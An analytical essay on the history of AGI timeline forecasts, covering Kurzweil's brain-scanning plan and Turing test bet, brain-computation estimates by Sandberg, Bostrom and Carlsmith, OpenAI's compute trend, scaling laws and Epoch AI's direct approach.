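Kurzweil always said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. Moravec relied on experiment and learning to produce the programs, whereas Kurzweil proposed basing them on the brain. Researchers would scan brains in enough detail to see the connections, work out what each region computes, and write software that does the same. They could begin by slicing and imaging a frozen brain. Later they could send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one, which he thought would be feasible by around 2030.

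Kurzweil did not think anyone would have to copy every connection. The genome contains only about a billion bytes, and he estimated that without the repetition, the brain's initial design takes up about 100 million, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. He cited Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds in real time, as an early success. The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a genome has to work inside a growing body and is not a description that an engineer can read. Kurzweil also wrote that the brain's complexity increases more than ten-million-fold through contact with the world. That added complexity is not in the initial design, so a machine would have to learn it or copy it from a particular person's brain.

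Kurzweil's timetable also relied on exponential progress in brain scanning. In 2005 he told Forbes that scanning resolution was roughly doubling each year, that researchers had already modelled a few dozen brain regions, and that effective models of most of the brain would follow in two decades. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote that the software of intelligence would be largely mastered by 2029.

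Kurzweil showed that data about the brain were growing quickly, but AI Impacts noted that he never converted that growth into years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so he had no grounds for saying that the two would arrive together. A scan with twice the resolution may bring much less than twice the understanding. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed Kurzweil's view that understanding grows exponentially at all.

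Brain mapping has progressed far more slowly than the plan required. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has several hundred thousand times as many. In 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported that Kurzweil expected scanners to be able to cover the whole human brain by 2020 to 2025.

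The most capable AI came from language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further on tasks and human feedback. Their design draws loosely on early ideas about neurons, but nobody derived it from a brain scan. Kurzweil came remarkably close to describing this in 2001, when he wrote that engineers could train large neural networks to understand language, that computers would read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that they could then go through all the world's literature. But he presented this as one of several possible routes and called reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling.

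The change of route also changes which hardware matters. A $1,000 computer that runs a finished mind at 10¹⁶ calculations per second would need about 300 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies spent enormous sums on each training run rather than waiting for computers to get cheaper, a possibility that Kurzweil's price target left out.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The rules, which Kurzweil published in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), are much stricter than those of most public contests. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to convince at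 least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test harder than it sounds. If a machine were so convincing that the judges ranked the candidates at random, and each judge called the lowest-ranked candidate the machine, the machine would pass a single trial only nine times in sixteen. Each session has at least three trials, but the published rules do not specify how to combine their results. Kurzweil may also pay for extra sessions before the final one in 2029.

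Passing the test would also be an odd measure of AGI. As Kurzweil points out, a machine that instantly solved any mathematical problem would be recognized as a machine, so it would have to hide its strengths to pass. A system could do all the cognitive work people can and still fail because nobody had trained it to impersonate a person for two hours.

The bet runs until the end of 2029. In October 2025, people on the forecasting site Metaculus who answered Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. He has not tried to claim victory early. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he tried the program himself, found it lacking and posted the transcript.

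### His account of his record

Kurzweil grades his other forecasts less strictly. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he assessed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and combined the first two groups to get a success rate of 86%. "Essentially correct" meant that a prediction was late by a few years, which he thought fair because the book made predictions by decade.

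Kurzweil often interprets his own predictions generously. He counted phones in pockets and music players pinned to blouses towards his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. *Kurzweil's predictions*, an independent check on the forum LessWrong, found that he had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour, though perhaps only because he remembered meaning something other than what he wrote. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint about his 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. If shrinking into a phone counts as disappearing, computers had arguably already disappeared when he made it.

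One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a later review of his forecasts for 2019, thought that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. This pattern is awkward for his method, because he forecast from hardware and measured that trend most carefully.

Kurzweil defends the 2029 date by pointing to his consistency. In the 2024 book he noted that he had held to it since 1999, while a 2018 survey of AI experts gave an aggregate date of around 2060. By May 2022 the Metaculus consensus had moved to 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026.

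### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has kept to a similar date for as long as Kurzweil has. He traces his forecast of roughly human-level AGI to 1999. In the late 2000s he expressed it as a probability distribution with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028, which implies even odds by about 2027. His 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036, as the blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009). Like Kurzweil, he began with hardware, and he expected computers with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to be common by 2020. No machine reached that speed in the TOP500 test until 2022, and only a handful of supercomputers followed in the next few years.

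Legg had a better idea of the software. When he reaffirmed the forecast in December 2011, he also predicted an early, partial AGI within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language. He said the system would learn essentially all of these abilities instead of having them programmed in. Learning was the method that worked, but his prediction did not include an estimate of how much training it would need.

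Shane Legg has barely changed the date of his forecast, but he now words it differently. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His earlier phrase, "roughly human level", could have meant either. If it meant minimal AGI, the forecast is on course by his own estimate, but if it meant full AGI, it has slipped into the early 2030s.

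### A date without its mechanism

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast may still turn out right, although the $1,000 computer was late and nobody reverse-engineered the brain. How much credit he would deserve depends on what others were predicting. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected human-level machines to take well over 100 years, the psychologist Gary Marcus thought fluent reading and reasoning might take 20 to 50 years, and Robin Hanson gave a century or more. Kurzweil deserves credit for insisting, despite such views, that cheap computation would produce human-level machines within decades.

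The specific date, 2029, deserves much less credit. Kurzweil expected brain scanning to supply the software, so its slow progress should have led him to push the date back, but he didn't. This suggests that 2029 rested more on a general confidence in exponential growth than on the plan he described. In 2024 he explained instead that researchers had proposed many-layered neural networks by the 1960s, and that these became practical once computation was cheap enough. He estimated that the price-performance of computation improved 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. This explanation fits the history well, but it provides no new basis for the date because it includes no estimate of how much computation a network needs to learn what people know.

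## How much computation the brain does

Moravec and Kurzweil each gave a single figure for the brain's computation, and Kurzweil's was 200 times as high as Moravec's. Two later studies examined the question much more carefully. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on scanning a particular brain and running a software copy that behaves as the original would. It estimated how much computation such a copy would need at each level of biological detail. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, Joseph Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, whether or not the machine works like a brain.

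### The cost of biological detail

In the emulation roadmap, the software comes from a brain scan. Kurzweil wanted engineers to work out what each brain region computes, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers could skip this step and, in principle, copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next.

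The computation required depends on how detailed the model has to be. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second. At a coarse level, the model has 10¹³ connections between groups of neurons and updates each one a hundred times a second with a single operation, which takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A spiking network simulates individual neurons and the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, they send each other. Finer models add the electrical state of each section of a neuron, then its chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when $1 million would buy the hardware for each level, using one growth curve for ordinary computers and another for supercomputers.

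| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of neuron sections | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Small molecules in each section | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

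Nobody knew what level of detail an emulation would need. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop put it somewhere between the spiking network and the small molecules, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that "exact numbers are not necessary", because a tenfold increase in complexity delayed the date by only about five years. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the electrical level is detailed enough.

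The table contains two errors. Carlsmith noticed that the roadmap's inputs for the spiking network (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. The bigger error is in the supercomputer dates, which start from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008. It cost about $100 million, not $1 million. By the roadmap's estimate, a dollar bought about 10 million FLOP/s of supercomputer in 2008, and this grew tenfold every 3.7 years. On those figures, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in about 2026, not 2019.

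The corrected date has proved fairly accurate. A million dollars' worth of RTX 5090 graphics cards from 2025 has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and just under 10¹⁸ in 4-bit. This leaves out the cost of the machines that house the cards, and supercomputer rankings use much more precise arithmetic. Still, the hardware for a spiking network costs roughly what the roadmap's price trend implied.

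Scanning is much further behind. According to the forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, expert reviewers of a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the automatic tracing. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours of work. Better software is rapidly reducing this time, but the example shows that the date when computers become powerful enough is a poor guide to when emulation will arrive. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many possible futures with different computing requirements, funding, scanning technology and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all, and the technology that caused the delay varied between simulations.

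### Carlsmith's four methods

An emulation has to copy the brain's workings, but a machine that only has to match the brain's performance might need less computation. Carlsmith compared his task to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in town. The number of bricks in that bridge is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He consulted more than 30 experts and made four kinds of estimate.

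He put the most weight on counting the brain's signals. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each receives a spike between once a second and once every ten seconds on average. The simplest model of a spike's effect is one addition, which raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations to cover more complicated effects:

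(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low firing rate explains much of the difference from Kurzweil, who assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection. Carlsmith relied on an estimate that an average of even 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Computation is also needed to determine when each neuron fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, this would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s using the simple units in artificial neural networks, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s using a classic, fairly detailed model of a neuron's electrical behaviour. Carlsmith thought the detailed model was more than enough. For learning, he allowed up to another 100 operations per spike, since many of the changes involved are slow. He expected other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that spread between cells, to add little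 because they are slower, less precise or rarer.

The weakest point is counting only the moments when a spike arrives. If a computer has to update every synapse a thousand times a second whether or not a spike arrives, even one operation per update takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This choice accounts for much of the gap between Carlsmith's figures and the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. Neurons may also do more computation than the simple models allow. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of one simulated cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculated that this would imply about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain, but he did not treat it as strong evidence because a smaller network might reproduce the same behaviour.

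Counting parts can also give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith applied the method to Nvidia's V100 chip as if he did not know how it worked. Counting one operation per transistor per clock tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip can do. Neuroscientists cannot yet rule out a similar overestimate for the brain. They have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but at the time of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations.

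A second way to estimate the brain's computation is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. Moravec did this with the retina. Carlsmith found that newer neural networks, which predict the retina's spikes instead of just detecting edges and movement, would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubted that the retina needs networks this large. The retina also differs from the rest of the brain, for instance in how little it learns.

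Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. If the classifier does the work of 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and fully human-level recognition would take 100 times the computation, then the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith admitted that both assumptions are close to guesses. The visual cortex does much more than name objects, so it may not make sense to ask what fraction of it a classifier replaces.

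Physics provides an upper limit of sorts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, which would limit a computer with the brain's energy supply to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But the brain might not compute in ordinary operations. In theory, a machine can do almost any computation while erasing very few bits, so a limit on erasures is not strictly a limit on computation. Carlsmith still thought the brain was unlikely to exceed 10²¹ FLOP/s. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so neurons seem far less efficient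 than a machine would have to be to get around the limit.

The fourth approach infers the brain's computing speed from how quickly it communicates internally. The research project AI Impacts estimated how many messages per second pass along the brain's connections and compared this with computers' scores on a standard test of how quickly they follow links in a network. In the few computers it examined, communication and arithmetic speed rose roughly in proportion. If the brain has the same ratio, it does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers chose that ratio for computers, and evolution may have produced a very different one in the brain. Carlsmith had not checked the estimate and discussed it only briefly.

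Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. His main range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, came from counting signals, though he called its low and high ends "neither principled nor fully independent". The 10¹⁵ figure is therefore a judgement based on incomplete evidence. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warned that his choice of experts may have favoured people who expected low figures. His estimate is still more useful than the earlier ones because it shows which assumptions would have to change, and by how much, to produce a different answer.

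### What the uncertainty costs in years

A range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers a factor of 10,000. This adds 35 years to a forecast if computation grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, about the rate at which graphics processors improve per dollar, but only six years if it grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, close to the recent growth of the largest training runs.

| Range of the requirement | Factor | Years at 1.3× a year | Years at 4.5× a year |
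|---|---|---|---|
| Any tenfold range | 10 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Carlsmith's main range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10⁴ | 35 | 6 |
| His central figure to the energy limit, 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ | 10⁶ | 53 | 9 |
| The workshop's range, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | 10⁷ | 61 | 11 |

Sandberg and Bostrom could say that exact numbers were unnecessary because they expected fairly fast growth. Even on their curves, the workshop's range of brain estimates covers 25 years for supercomputers and 45 for ordinary computers. The faster growth in the right-hand column applies to training. If a forecaster derives the size of the training run from a brain estimate, any error in that estimate carries over. When training budgets grow this quickly, a forecast can look precise even if its brain estimate is very poor.

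The precision disappears if budgets stop growing. Suppose a forecaster's requirement is 10,000 times too low, and training compute grows 4.5 times a year for three more years before slowing to 1.3 times a year. Compute grows about 90-fold in the first three years, and the remaining factor of 110 takes another 18 years. The error therefore shifts the date by 21 years, rather than the six it would have if the faster growth had continued.

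### A brain's worth of arithmetic on one chip

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to the company's specifications. Its successor, the B200, reaches about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit arithmetic, which Carlsmith guessed would be precise enough for modelling a synapse. If his central estimate is right, single chips have for several years had enough raw speed to match a human brain. Reaching 10¹⁷, the top of his main range, takes about 22 B200s at peak speed, which many companies can afford. The uncertainty in that range therefore now mostly affects how much a finished system would cost to run, rather than when the hardware to run it will be available.

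Matching the brain also requires enough memory, which Carlsmith's estimate assumes is available. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 has about 0.18 terabytes of memory, so a system that stored information the way the brain does would need roughly 550 to 5,500 chips just to hold it. An artificial system might store its information much more compactly.

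Nobody had AGI in 2022, but this does not refute the figure of 10¹⁵, since Carlsmith's claim was only about how much computation would be enough with the right software. But chips had already reached his central figure, so it cannot be used as Moravec or Kurzweil would have used it, as a threshold that hardware has yet to reach. If the figure is right, the remaining delay must have another cause, such as memory, training or ideas.

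Even an exact figure for the brain's computation would not give a date for artificial general intelligence, because engineers are not trying to build a brain. They may need much less computation, since evolution had to work with slow, unreliable cells, a small energy supply and a skull of limited size, and brains are very inefficient at some tasks, such as arithmetic. According to the same forum post, emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. But engineers may also need more computation than the brain uses, because the designs they can find by training may be less efficient than the brain's.

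The figure also leaves out the computation needed to find the design. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games against itself to learn Go. Studying neurons and synapses reveals little about how much practice AGI would need. Carlsmith knew this, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra was already using his estimate as one input to a forecast of how much computation training would take.

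## OpenAI's compute trend and the scaling laws

Moravec and Kurzweil tracked how much computation a fixed sum of money would buy. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) instead measured how much was used to train well-known AI systems. It reported that this amount had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as transistor counts do, would have multiplied it by seven over the same period. The analysis gave forecasters a much steeper growth curve than Moravec's or Kurzweil's, and one that measured training, but it was not a forecast of AGI, since it gave neither a milestone nor a compute requirement.

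### How OpenAI measured the trend

OpenAI based its trend line on fifteen systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The researchers chose well-known results that used a lot of computation for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate it. Where a paper described the network fully, they counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, which they usually assumed was a third of the peak. For AlexNet the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

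OpenAI aimed for its estimates of training computation to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Even if AlexNet had used three times its estimate and AlphaGo Zero only a third of its own, the doubling time would have been about four months. The choice of systems matters more, because OpenAI picked them partly for their heavy use of computation. By OpenAI's figures, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used roughly a twenty-thousandth as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. The trend line therefore shows how much computation the most ambitious projects used, which can be far more than an important advance needs.

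OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that the computation they used doubled about every two years until 2012. Moravec reported that the computers typically used for AI hardly got faster between 1960 and 1990, but he was describing the speed of a typical researcher's machine, while OpenAI counted the total computation behind headline results in machine learning. They could both be right, since a few projects with faster machines or longer runs could have kept up with Moore's law while most researchers did not. OpenAI's estimates for the older systems are also rough, because it aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

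### Chips, clusters and money

OpenAI's worked examples show that little of the growth came from faster chips. The table compares AlexNet with two projects from 2016: the image classifier Xception and Neural Architecture Search, in which a program tried thousands of network designs.

| | AlexNet | Xception | Neural Architecture Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 60 | 800 |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 30 | 28 |
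| Peak speed per chip, FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10¹² | 8.5 × 10¹² | 4.2 × 10¹² |
| Training compute relative to AlexNet | 1 | 880 | 5,400 |

Xception used 30 times as many chips as AlexNet for 5.5 times as long, and the chips were 5.4 times as fast. These factors multiply to about 880. For Neural Architecture Search, the total was 5,400, to which the number of chips contributed a factor of 400 and faster chips a factor of only 2.7.

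Larger training runs required both money and ways to divide the work among many chips. According to OpenAI, most projects between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight graphics processors because the infrastructure for using more was uncommon. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. New training methods and specialised chips such as Google's TPUs then raised the limit.

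Growth this fast could not last long. Compute for the largest training runs was growing roughly tenfold a year, so if a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation each year, the cost of those runs had to rise about sevenfold a year. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and the world's total hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. A $5 million hardware bill that rises sevenfold every year passes $1 trillion in a little over six years. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought it could continue for several more years.

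Growth did slow, but part of the difference comes from how it was measured. In 2022 researchers repeated the analysis with a much larger dataset and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, or a little over fourfold growth a year. OpenAI's trend line had ended at an outlier, AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, out of its trend because most of their training compute went into simulating games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

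Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a growth rate in training compute of 4.4× a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5× a year since 2020. If OpenAI's tenfold annual growth had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run would have taken nearly 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of that, and was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

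Larger clusters are still the biggest source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a leading training run has grown 1.69× a year, the length of the run 1.53× and the speed of the hardware 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, these make up about 40%, a third and just over a quarter of the growth. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year. Combined with the 49% yearly gain in AI chips' performance per dollar, this implies that compute grows about 5.2× a year, which is close to the measured rate. Higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of that growth on the same logarithmic scale.

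The two divisions overlap, because a longer training run costs more even if the company buys no extra chips. But companies cannot keep lengthening their runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

### A measured return on computation

A growth curve does not show what the extra computation achieves. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI addressed this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted the next token of text it had not seen. The error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model had given to the token that actually came next. With model size and data in suitable proportion, the error followed a power law:

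L ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. These returns are poor, but they were regular enough for a company to estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it.

The power law cannot hold forever, because it implies that the error eventually falls to zero. Some of any text is unpredictable, however good the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind allowed for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

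L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with C = 6ND

E is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become. The second term is the extra error from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on only D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any additional compute for larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of training data should grow about as fast as the number of parameters.

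GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how the formula works. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

C = 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. With Hoffmann's fitted constants (E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34, b = 0.28), the predicted error is

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

For GPT-3, the shortage of data adds four times as much error as the limited size of the model, so the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. By the same formula, a model with about 25 billion parameters, trained on about 2 trillion tokens, would have made the best use of the same compute.

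The constants needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered much of the original data from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. For GPT-3 the corrected formula gives

1.82 + 0.06 + 0.13 = 2.01

The correction barely changes the predicted total error, but it lowers the part above the floor E from 0.31 to 0.19. That makes a large difference to a forecast that depends on how close a model is to the floor. The correction also doubles the best model size for GPT-3's compute, to about 53 billion parameters.

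Both versions of the formula predict a model's error on text, but neither gives the error at which a model would qualify as AGI or could do a scientist's job. Human performance does not provide a threshold either, because language models already predict the next token better than people do. With the scaling laws, forecasters could use a measurement of how much more computation improved a model instead of guessing, but they still needed a way to connect that measurement to a milestone.

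### The direct approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to make this connection without reference to the brain. They asked how much training a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its long outputs from human work. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the direct approach, assumes that a model indistinguishable from a competent person is at least as competent. For instance, if a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program probably plays at about grandmaster level, since most games end sooner.

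The milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that, if widely used, would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Barnett and Besiroglu judged that automating scientific research would probably be enough to reach it. The software would come from training a model to imitate text, at a scale large enough for it to write papers an expert could not identify as artificial.

The link to the scaling law comes from information theory. Under certain assumptions, E is the true unpredictability of the text, and the error above E measures how much the model's output differs from human writing. Call this difference G. It is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 units of evidence on average. If human judges need s times as many tokens as the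 ideal judge, the average number needed is

k ≈ 1.76 × s / G

Suppose that s is 50 and that the outputs must pass as human for 5,600 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the length of a typical scientific paper. Then G has to fall to about 0.016. If the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, Hoffmann's original constants imply that this takes about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The corrected constants imply about 2 × 10²⁹, more than a hundred times less. Both figures assume the algorithms of the early 2020s.

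The choice of k and s matters even more. With the original constants, G falls so slowly that making the required text ten times as long raises the compute requirement about three-million-fold. Epoch AI took its values from polls of its own staff. Its 80% interval for k ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone moves the requirement by about 13 orders of magnitude. For s, the 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290, which moves it by nearly ten more orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's brain-based forecast for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own method had the same problem.

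To get a date, Epoch AI used projections of investment, hardware and algorithms to estimate the effective compute available each year, and compared this with the compute requirement. It lowered the requirement, for example from 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰, because the method gives an upper bound. It also took into account that training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

The resulting model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median year was 2029, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2025 and 2084. An early version had given a 50% chance by about 2041. Epoch AI later changed how it treated the upper bound and raised its estimates of how quickly investment would grow and algorithms would improve. It presented the result as an illustration of what current trends would imply, not as its authors' overall view.

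In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) found the method elegant and recommended publishing it, but stressed that it gives only an upper bound on the compute needed, and only if the scaling laws continue to hold. It is an upper bound because, as with the Turing test, a model can be competent without being able to pass as human.

Sempere also questioned the method's assumption that human judges gather evidence in the same direction as an ideal judge, only more slowly. Sempere pointed out that people who knew they were slow could correct for it, and that people sometimes mistake which conclusion the evidence supports. A model might also write almost perfectly but be identifiable by one rare kind of mistake. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring s by showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they were 90% sure whether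 a person had written it. This would narrow one of the two ranges, though an expert reading scientific papers might differ from a volunteer reading ordinary text.

Extrapolating from text to research is a more serious difficulty. Hoffmann's constants come from general text, and models may learn scientific writing at a different rate. A finished paper also leaves out most of the experiments and failed attempts that led to it. A model that had learned only what papers look like could write a convincing report of an experiment that nobody had carried out. Barnett and Besiroglu could reply that a judge with unlimited time and tools would catch this. But the judge might then have to repeat the experiment, and the compute needed to fool such a judge is hard to derive from a formula for error on text.

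According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, American adults recognised images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as artificial about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. This is good evidence that the newer models can make realistic pictures, but it is little evidence of their other abilities. The direct approach needs a task so broad that imitating it successfully would require most of a researcher's abilities.

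Unlike estimates of the brain's computation, this method can be tested on narrower tasks before AGI arrives. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested using it to calculate the compute needed for human-level chess and Go, then comparing the results with what successful programs had used.

### Reinforcement learning

The direct approach assumed that developers would keep training larger models to imitate text. They still do this, in a stage called pre-training, but they now follow it with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent "reasoning model" trained this way. It writes out its reasoning at length before answering, so its performance also depends on how much computation it uses to answer.

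Reinforcement learning initially added little to the compute used in training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts it at 3.75% of pre-training compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model. But reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor, o3. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

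The returns follow a different curve. Khatri and colleagues measured the share of test problems that a model solves, R, as compute C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, M the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. In the largest experiment, which used 100,000 hours of processor time, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

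Extrapolating from a curve fitted to training runs is useful for planning a run but not yet a basis for long-range forecasts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale to the same training runs. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting, although only the S-curve levels off. When the researchers continued training to nearly twice the compute, the predictions held up well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning. A forecast of AGI would have to extend such a curve much further and to many more kinds of work.

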